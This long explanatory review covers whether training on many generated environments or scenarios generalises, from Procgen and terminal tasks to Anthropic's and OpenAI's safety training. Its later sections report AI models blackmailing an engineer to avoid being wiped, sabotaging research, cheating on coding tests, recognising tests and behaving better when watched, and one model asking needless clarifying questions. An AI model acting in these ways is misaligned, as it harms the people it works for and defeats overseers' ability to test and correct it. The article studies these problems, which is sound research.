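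Telling these explanations apart would require training the same model with and without similar environments, or measuring how close each hidden environment is to the training data before seeing the score. Without such a measure, anyone can explain a success by saying that the training data must have covered it, and no one can refute the claim. A correct answer also doesn't show which rule a model used, or whether a person would recognise that rule.

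## Does practice in many generated environments carry over to new ones?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show how much practice in similar environments helps, but researchers have tested this on smaller models. An environment is a program that presents a situation, carries out the model's actions and reports what happened. It can be a video game, an online shop or a computer's command line. Models usually train in environments by reinforcement learning, which rewards their own answers. Supervised fine-tuning instead teaches them to imitate answers written by a person or another model.

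A program can often calculate the reward. In one type of coding task from Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, the model sees a function and has to find an input that produces a given output. The program runs the function on the model's answer and awards 1 point if the output is right and 0 if it isn't. Nobody has to write out a solution first, and any input that works counts. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and attempt i gets the weight

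Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₈)/8

where rᵢ is its reward. If two of the eight attempts are right, each of those gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

A task stops being useful once the model always solves it, so developers need a steady supply of new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Writing them by hand is expensive. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) say in *Endless Terminals* that existing benchmarks for command-line work offer at most a few hundred tasks, far too few for this kind of training. Many developers now use programs and language models to generate tasks and environments in bulk.

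### Thousands of levels of one game

Researchers generated environments for simpler systems before they did so for language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program creates the levels. In the first game, CoinRun, which came from an earlier paper, the player has to avoid obstacles and reach a gold coin.

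Cobbe and colleagues trained agents (systems that act in an environment step by step) on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

In another experiment, the agents played the levels in the same order every time and went back to the first one whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Larger networks did better on new levels, whereas in the regression experiments wider networks memorised more.

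Each Procgen game is one task family, so thousands of extra levels add more instances of the same task but no new kinds of task. The test levels were also new instances of the same games. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks Procgen as the easiest benchmark in its comparison because only the colours and layouts vary from level to level.

### What "more environments" can mean

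In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for using the term "environment scaling" for three different practices.

| What the developer adds | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories (records of attempts) | The task and the shop | A thousand more attempts to buy the same blue mug |
| Tasks | The shop | Orders for other goods, with other budgets |
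| Environments | Neither | Shops with different controls, search tools or error messages |

Formally, they describe an environment as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

where S is the set of possible states, A the available actions, T the way actions change the state, O the possible observations, Ω the process that produces them and Y the feedback. A new environment must change at least one of these in a way that the agent could notice. To measure the change, they compare what an agent would experience over H steps in two environments, E and E′:

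d(E, E′) = sup_π D(P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′))

Here z is one step of the agent's experience, π is a policy, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The formula takes the largest difference found by any policy in a chosen set. If it is zero, the two environments are the same to the agent, however much their code differs. The measure is less useful for deciding whether a difference matters, since merely rewording a shop's greeting would also produce a score above zero.

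An environment's rules determine how it responds to an agent's actions. They are distinct from the procedure for solving a task, but changing them usually changes the procedure too. For example, buying a mug takes different steps in a shop without a search box. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents can learn to adapt to such changes only by practising in environments with different rules. Their position paper contains no experiments, and they accept that training on more tasks may be enough for a product that always works in the same environment. By their definitions, a new Procgen level is a new task rather than a new environment, because it changes the starting situation but not the game's rules.

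### New tasks on the command line

*Endless Terminals* mostly adds tasks in Zhang and colleagues' sense, despite having "Scaling RL Environments" in its subtitle, because the agent always types commands and reads the output. A language model writes each task, such as analysing a log file, along with a hidden record of the right result. It then sets up a small virtual computer for the task and writes tests to check the final state of the files. Finally, OpenAI's o3 tries each task 16 times, and the program discards the tasks that o3 never solves, about half of the total. This removes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones that are too hard for o3.

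Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models on the resulting 3,255 tasks. They tested the models on new generated tasks, on a development set from another project that includes general software engineering, and on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-written benchmark.

| Model | New generated tasks | Other project's tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
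| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal work | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

On TerminalBench, which has 89 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B solved about one more task after training and the best model solved about five more, gains that Gandhi and colleagues call substantial. Of the models trained, Qwen2.5-7B improved most on the generated tasks and least on TerminalBench, so improvement on the generated tasks was a poor guide to improvement on TerminalBench.

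TerminalBench is both harder than the generated tasks and different from them, and the results don't separate the two effects. The best model got stuck repeating the same commands in 39 per cent of the tasks it never solved. It solved none of the mathematics, machine-learning or model-training tasks, which Gandhi and colleagues think their generator may not have covered well enough. Most of the benefit was limited to new instances of the generated tasks, even though the agent used almost the same interface in TerminalBench.

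### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured both kinds of distance with the same models. They used five environments: WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft), AlfWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a grid world). They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B solved them before training.

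Practice on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on hard shopping tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent, while practice on hard tasks raised it to 81.4. Across the five environments, easy tasks produced between 64 and 94 per cent of the improvement that hard tasks did. In the LPDS experiment with maths problems, easy variants had produced less than half of the improvement that hard variants did. The agents probably gained a lot from learning how each environment works, which they can learn from any task in it.

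Xi and colleagues then tested each trained model in the environments it had never seen. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
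| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised scores by an average of 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with an unfamiliar one, so some of the learning carried over to new rules, but usually not much.

Practice on SearchQA improved the shopping score by 18.5 points, one of the two largest changes in unfamiliar environments. In the example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Both environments reward this skill, and it can carry over even though their controls differ.

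Practice in BabyAI lowered the agent's shopping score by 18.3 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list, which the other environments don't provide. This dependence could only show up in an environment without the list, so more BabyAI tasks would not have revealed it.

Training in a second environment didn't reliably solve the problem. An agent that trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 per cent in the shop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then in SearchQA did better in TextCraft and AlfWorld, by 15.6 and 10.0 points, than agents that trained in the opposite order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an easier environment to a harder one, but the second environment may also have broken the habit of relying on the list.

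Training on all five environments together gave strong results in all of them, but it left no environment with new rules for testing. The models tested in unfamiliar environments had trained in only one or two, so those tests don't show what training in hundreds of different environments would do.

### One kind of coding problem or four

Sancaktar and colleagues held the number of problems fixed and varied the number of environments. One version of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 problems in which it had to write a function from a description and examples. Another trained on 5,000 of those and 5,000 from each of three other environments, in which it had to predict a function's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes a test fail.

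The model that trained in four environments did better on mathematics than the other version, though neither had practised it in this stage of training. On new coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed in a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues report the scores only as curves, so it is hard to tell exactly how large these differences are.

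The gain in mathematics shows transfer to a different subject, which goes further than transfer to new instances of the same task. However, Qwen3-8B had already learned mathematics in its earlier training, and the experiment can't show that the variety of tasks caused the gain. Predicting a function's output requires step-by-step calculation, much like solving a maths problem, so a model trained on 20,000 problems of that one kind might have improved just as much.

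Sancaktar and colleagues found that increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little, and performance still levelled off early. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 worked better on most coding measures than using all 81,000 real ones.

They also tested whether easier versions of a hard problem help a model solve it. They made 1,012 chains of related problems. One began with finding the angle between two compass bearings and ended with a harder task about the routes leaving each point on a map. For comparison, they used unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard problems in its training, but made only a marginal difference on the benchmarks. The unrelated problems were more varied, which may have made up for the lack of easier versions.

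### Does supervised training memorise?

All the models in these experiments improved through reinforcement learning (RL), and the training method may affect how well the practice transfers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) claim that models memorize under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but generalize under RL. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on one version of a task and tested it on another.

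In the card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, the prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. Under the new rule this sum is 27, and one right answer is 13 × 2 − 8/4. In the second task, the model follows directions through real streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

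| Changed version of the task | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The street scores are percentages of correct steps, not of completed routes. A score of 1.3 per cent is worse than choosing at random among a handful of allowed actions, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. Relative directions change the available actions, which makes this a new environment by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Reinforcement learning therefore improved performance under new rules, though only slightly in the card game, where the model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands.

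The theory of augmentation predicts the supervised result. A king was worth 10 in every training example, so the model could ignore that part of the prompt and still answer correctly. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning also used only one version of the rule but did not have the same effect. It strengthens answers that the model already gives, so it may disturb existing abilities less. Xi and colleagues cite several earlier studies that suggest this. The model also practised revising its answers after feedback from a checker, and Chu and colleagues found that allowing more revisions improved generalisation.

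Their title is too strong as a general rule. They ran reinforcement learning only after some supervised training, which they found necessary to stabilise the format of the model's answers. The agent that came to depend on BabyAI's list of actions shows that reinforcement learning can teach a shortcut. Their supervised models trained under a single rule, so the comparison doesn't show how supervised training would do with more varied examples.

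### Several solutions to the same map

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the examples in supervised training. Their models had to find a path across a grid to a treasure without falling into a lake. The 1,000 training maps ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 cells, and the test maps went up to 10 × 10. Most maps have more than one correct path, so the researchers could add solutions without adding maps.

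This kind of augmentation adds solutions to each problem instead of changing the problem. A model that sees only one path through each map may learn that other good moves are wrong, and the extra solutions show it that those moves also work. In the table, the first test uses larger maps on which the treasure is further from the start than in training. For the second, the researchers placed the training maps inside 10 × 10 grids, so that only the distance was new.

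| Solutions per training map | Larger maps, longer distances | Same map size, longer distances |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 55% |
| Up to three | 89% | 62% |
| Up to five | 86% | 85% |
| Every shortest path | 91% | 85% |

These supervised models generalised to a wider range. The written steps in the solutions mattered even more than the number of solutions. With one solution per map, a model that learned to give only the moves solved 7 per cent of the maps in the first test. A model that also learned to explain each move and write out the new coordinates solved 83 per cent.

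Results for Qwen3.5-2B support part of Chu and colleagues' claim. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved 78 per cent of the maps in the first test and 64 per cent in the second. Supervised training with one solution per map lowered these scores to 50 and 37 per cent. With up to three solutions per map, the scores were 84 and 59 per cent. Supervised training can therefore damage an ability that a model already has, and more varied solutions can prevent some or all of the damage. Neuhaus and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on the same maps, so their results don't show which method is better.

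The benefit shrank on maps where even the shortest path has to double back around lakes and use all four directions, a kind of path that was rare in training. On larger maps of this type, accuracy was 2 per cent with one solution per training map, 13 per cent with up to five and 3 per cent with every shortest path. On maps of familiar sizes, it was 14, 45 and 13 per cent. The models had learned to follow longer paths of a familiar kind, but not a search procedure that worked on any map.

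Solutions that spelled out such a procedure helped somewhat. They followed A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed the cells already explored and those still to try. With these solutions, the model reached 17 per cent accuracy on the larger four-direction maps. Training on another 1,000 maps that needed all four directions raised this to 55 per cent. The model also improved on paths with more turns, which the new maps did not target, and on average did no worse on the original tests. The same extra maps raised the ordinary step-by-step model's accuracy from 2 to 36 per cent, but that model lost accuracy on most of the original tests.

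## Does safety training on many scenarios teach a principle?

Developers also use generated scenarios to change how a model behaves when it could do harm. If a model misbehaves in a safety test, its developer can write thousands of similar scenarios, train the model to behave well in them and test it again. A better score may mean that the model has learned a principle, such as not harming people to protect its own goals, or it may mean that the model has only learned what the test looks like.

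*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a repair, carried out on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had published a set of fictional ethical dilemmas in 2025. In one, a model working through a company's emails finds messages showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the report, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

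### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers mainly used three honeypots, scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Although the training scenarios closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

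The researchers then kept the scenarios but generated new responses with a passage added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The most effective passage described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. They removed the passage before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only its effect on the responses. These responses contained more discussion of ethics, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as many tokens of such transcripts, about 85 million, lowered it to about 1 per cent.

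This comparison is fairly clean because the AI behaves well in every transcript of both sets and the scenarios come from the same pool. Repeating some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results. What the AI wrote about its choice therefore mattered more than the choice itself, much as AbstRaL's gains on maths problems with irrelevant details depended on how the solutions were laid out. A transcript in which an AI explains why falsifying records would be wrong fits fewer rules than one in which it ignores a chance to cheat, since an AI that ignores the chance could just be following a rule like "get on with the task".

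The difference was one of degree, though. In an example from the plain set, the AI already refuses to sabotage a rival because that would compromise its integrity. The added passage also encouraged deference and openness, so it may have changed more than the reasons. The 3 per cent is the result for the best of several passages, so it probably overstates the improvement a little.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

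In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it only has to reply.

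Training on three million tokens of this advice improved the honeypot results as much as training on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate as zero, but later comparisons imply about 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that training on prompts very like the honeypots did not improve results on this held-out assessment. Training on advice therefore taught the model something that carried over from chat to action, and from the honeypots to other tests. In the terms used for the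 apple problems, this is a new kind of variation.

Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the generated honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. This is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

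### Reasons, quality and distance

Most of the comparisons changed several things at once, so they don't establish that reasons generalise better than examples, or that training far from the test works better than training near it.

| Comparison | Result | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios, plain or reasoned responses | 15% or 3% misbehaviour | Type of scenario, good behaviour | Ethical reasoning, tone, possibly length |
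| Advice, with or without a final rewrite | 1% or 19% misbehaviour | Method of writing the questions | Whatever the rewrite altered |
| Advice or reasoned similar scenarios | Equal, with 28 times less advice | Model and test | Format, topics, method of writing responses, amount |
| Chats with or without added tools | Slightly faster improvement | User's request | Tools and system prompts |

The second row is the most informative. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each question, improved it and answered it under instructions to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Skipping the step that improved the questions raised the misbehaviour rate only to 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while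 skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19 per cent.

Training on the advice without the rewrite was therefore barely better than no extra training, and no better than training on the plain similar scenarios. Because the advice data is unlike the test, the model cannot have improved by recognising familiar scenarios. This makes the improvement more convincing, but the difference from the test did not itself make the data effective. The rewrite may also have changed the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so its effect cannot be attributed to the reasons alone. Separating the two would require a version with the same recommendations and no reasons, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report.

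They also do not report applying the same rewrite to the similar scenarios, so the advice may have done better in the wider assessment because it was further from the honeypots or because its answers were better. The advice was also closer to the test than it looks, because the program that generated the dilemmas started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests.

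The comparison in the last row used reinforcement learning. The researchers took chats in which a user makes a harmful request, left the request unchanged, and added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. With these additions, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The researchers call the difference "small but significant" in the results section and substantial in the introduction. Because the tools and the prompts changed together, either could be responsible.

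Sonnet 4's good behaviour also depended on surface details before any repair. In a research-sabotage scenario, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which should make no difference to a model that has learned a principle about sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like the AIs in the fiction in its training data. If so, added tools and varied prompts may help by teaching it that the same standards apply in unfamiliar settings, as rewordings helped the robots.

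Anthropic made the training data, the models and the tests, and its researchers describe trying many versions of the datasets as one of the most important parts of the work. Choosing the version with the best honeypot score tunes the method to the honeypots, even if the training data contains none.

Researchers at Google DeepMind provide a partial independent check. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice, written to show a list of desirable traits, and tested it in four unfamiliar settings. The model played a therapist whose client has delusions, came under pressure to break constraints, faced Anthropic-style dilemmas, and talked with an automated auditor that spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait. The training helped in all four settings, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. They had used the auditor to refine their method, so the other three results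 are better evidence. They did not compare training on advice with training on test-like scenarios, so their results support the claim that the training transfers to new settings but not any particular explanation of why.

They also saw a model learn the wrong rule from reasonable examples. To teach it to check what users want, they wrote examples in which it asks the user to clarify a vague question. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted the rule "always ask" as well as they fitted the intended one.

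### A specification before the examples

If the examples fit several principles, a developer could tell the model beforehand which one they illustrate. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this in work for Anthropic. A model specification, like Claude's constitution, describes how a model should behave. During midtraining, which comes between the first training on a huge collection of text and fine-tuning, the model reads generated documents that discuss the specification.

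In their simplest experiment, the training chats expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things, a fondness for American things or just a liking for certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by American values. Both then trained on the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

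This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation better than anything in *Teaching Claude Why*, because the examples were identical. The researchers also addressed the problem of the apple variants in an unusual way, by describing the rule they wanted instead of adding examples that break the unwanted one. But a preference for cheap things is an easy principle for a language model to learn, because it can already predict what things cost.

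They then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, where an email agent finds out that the company may replace it. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify any means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
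| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misbehaviour. Neither documents alone nor examples alone reduced misbehaviour nearly as much as the two combined. However, the test differed from the training more in format than in subject, since the specification directly addressed self-preservation.

More examples could also make up for the missing documents. As Li, Wichers and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3's misbehaviour fell to almost zero, even though it was trained only on examples with written reasoning. With misbehaviour that low, the test could not show any difference between the two models, so it is unclear whether they would behave alike on a harder test.

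Another of their experiments compared three specifications built around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at stopping the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. The wider coverage from sub-rules therefore helped too, and reasons had only a small advantage in Qwen3, which rarely misused the rules to begin with.

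### Documents that did not carry over

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that training on documents about AIs could improve a model's behaviour without a specification. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Extra documents about good behaviour lowered the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

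OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with a reasoning model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the same documents (about 340 million tokens), in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and a third on neither set. All three then had the usual training in mathematics, code and other reasoning, but no safety training, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the documents.

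On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies scored in the expected order. The difference was smaller on textbook questions, which were a little less similar to the documents. In more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did best. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

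OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may merely have made alignment more prominent. That would explain why training on descriptions of bad behaviour sometimes helped. The result is also some evidence against the idea that giving reasons is enough, because these documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models were not shown examples of good behaviour after the documents. In the experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues, documents worked well only when such examples followed. This may be because documents mainly help a model to interpret the examples.

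That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by only a small set of general chats. Blackmail still fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents were not about blackmail. The advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning, but in environments chosen to reward harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's models went through reasoning training unrelated to safety. Nobody has given that kind of training to a model trained on Anthropic's documents, or followed OpenAI's documents with Anthropic's examples.

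The documents also differed. OpenAI used one family of invented scenarios about various AIs, while Anthropic generated thousands of kinds of document, many about Claude's own character. The amount of text is a less likely cause, because Anthropic's corpus was similar in size, with over 300 million tokens.

Timing probably isn't the cause either. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader suggested that a model should train on the documents before it has any idea of itself, or it may treat the specification as a role to play. OpenAI's documents did come early, but the Qwen models were trained as assistants before they were trained on theirs, and the method worked on them.

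The two companies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. On OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, the model trained on text about good AIs did better than the other two. Google DeepMind's researchers worked with documents for weeks without seeing any benefit. Their early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

### What happens to the test

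A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes training models on the decisions that matter most, as well as on ordinary chats. Developers would generate many scenarios in which, for example, a user argues that the model should copy its weights out of the company's control, or the model realises that it could steer people towards a world they would like better. The scenarios would vary in the decision and in details such as setting and length. The post argues that a model should not face such a choice for the first time when the stakes are real.

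One reader replied that Anthropic seemed to have done this with Sonnet 4.5, and that it had made the model better at recognising tests. The reader also called keeping a held-out set "the whole hard part". The author agreed that this was bad news but thought more varied scenarios might help, because a few examples in the same form are easy to recognise as tests.

When a model is trained on scenarios close to a test, the test measures only how it handles new instances of familiar scenarios, as with the grainy photographs. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was therefore weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. A model can also learn to recognise tests in general, which image classifiers had no reason to do. A model that learned the shortcut of behaving well when a situation looks artificial would pass every artificial test and fail only in real use, where its behaviour isn't scored.

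Some evidence suggests that models learn this shortcut. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic and two outside evaluators found the model much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and apparently better behaved when it did. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic looked for internal features that had become stronger during Sonnet 4.5's alignment training, and many of those it found related to fake or suspicious content. Another talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, reports that training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against secret misbehaviour cut it about thirtyfold, but the models' awareness of their situation rose at the same time. The drop therefore reflects an unknown mix of better behaviour and better detection of tests.

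*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's test results, argues that recognising tests is not the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's improvement, since the model also did well in situations it could easily meet in real use. It is also unclear whether training on honeypots taught the model to recognise tests, because no published work compares the same model trained with and without them. That comparison would need tests that the model mistakes for real work.

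## Do people learn rules from variants in the same way?

People are often said to learn a rule from a few examples, while a network needs thousands and may still learn only the examples. Psychologists have tested both claims, sometimes by giving people and networks the same material.

### Variety in human learning

People also benefit from varied examples. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays, which at full strength would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Before trying the puzzle, people read stories with a similar solution, such as one about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads.

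Reading one story helped little, even with a statement of the principle or a diagram. People who read two such stories and described what they had in common solved the puzzle more often, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve it. Adding the statement or the diagram to the two stories also helped. Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparing the stories led people to form a schema, a general description that leaves out the soldiers and the fortress. But many people still missed the connection until the experimenters gave them a hint.

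In *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization* (2022), Limor Raviv, Gary Lupyan and Shawn Green reviewed research from many fields on variety in learning. They concluded that more varied examples usually slow early learning but lead to wider generalisation later. They also distinguish the number of examples from how much the examples differ, much as experiments on neural networks separate depth from breadth.

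### Infants and the ABA pattern

The best-known evidence that people learn rules from few examples comes from infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Gary Marcus and colleagues played each infant two minutes of artificial speech made up of only 16 different sentences. Some infants heard sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, and most attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Li and Webb's networks learned the same two patterns, but those trained on 200 examples failed on new ones.

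Critics questioned whether the infants had learned a rule. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before, and it could then tell the patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus replied that the training signal had supplied the rule, because something outside the network had to decide which syllables matched. Infants have also heard months of speech before the experiment, which adds to the two minutes of training they get in it.

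The result itself may not be reliable. Andreea Geambaşu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original recordings. They reported in 2023 that the infants listened equally long to both patterns. Related experiments have had mixed results, so the original study is weak evidence of what people can do before they have much experience.

The evidence for adults is stronger. In a review of human generalisation, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) cite experiments in which people learned an abstract pattern from sequences and then remembered new sequences better when the sequences followed the same pattern.

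### A Sudoku technique

Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, taught a Sudoku technique to 271 people who had not played before. The technique finds the digit that must go in a marked cell because no other cell in the same row (or column) can hold it. A tutorial explained the technique on one puzzle without stating a general rule. The 25 practice puzzles kept the same row or column and the same marked cell, and their answers came from the same four digits. People got an explanation after every mistake. The 64 test puzzles changed the digits, the position, or whether the technique applied to a row or a column, separately and in combination.

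Only 88 people, about a third, solved the practice puzzles reliably by the end. Many of the others narrowed the answer to two digits and guessed. But the solvers had learned something general. Their speed and accuracy did not measurably change when the answers used new digits. Switching between rows and columns lowered their accuracy to 85 per cent at first and made them about 25 per cent slower, but both effects soon faded. Nam and McClelland estimate that 93 per cent of the solvers were using a successful strategy by the tenth practice puzzle.

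Nam and McClelland trained a network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It solved nearly all the puzzles with new positions, including those that switched between rows and columns, but none with new digits. The network used the same weights for every cell, but not for every digit. When they made it share weights across digits too, it also solved the puzzles with new digits. The architecture therefore determined which changes the network could handle, as Marcus had argued with his copying network. Like people, the modified network needed only 25 different puzzles, but it had to repeat them until it had seen about 40,000 in total.

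People don't have an architecture designed for Sudoku, so the solvers must have known from some other source that the digits were interchangeable. Nam and McClelland suggest that the source was schooling, since algebra gives students years of practice in treating numbers as examples of a variable. Of the 40 people who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school, none became solvers, compared with 44 per cent of those who had taken both. This is only a correlation, and people who take these courses may differ in other ways.

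People who solved the puzzles consistently were also more often able to explain their strategy. Among people who got a final puzzle right, raters judged the explanation valid in 79 per cent of ratings for consistent solvers and 12 per cent for guessers. They found none of the consistent solvers' explanations clearly invalid.

The comparison favours people because it includes only the most successful third of them, and because they received explanations that the network could not use. Nam and McClelland expect that most people would have learned much more slowly, if at all, from right and wrong answers alone.

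### Boards with and without a rule

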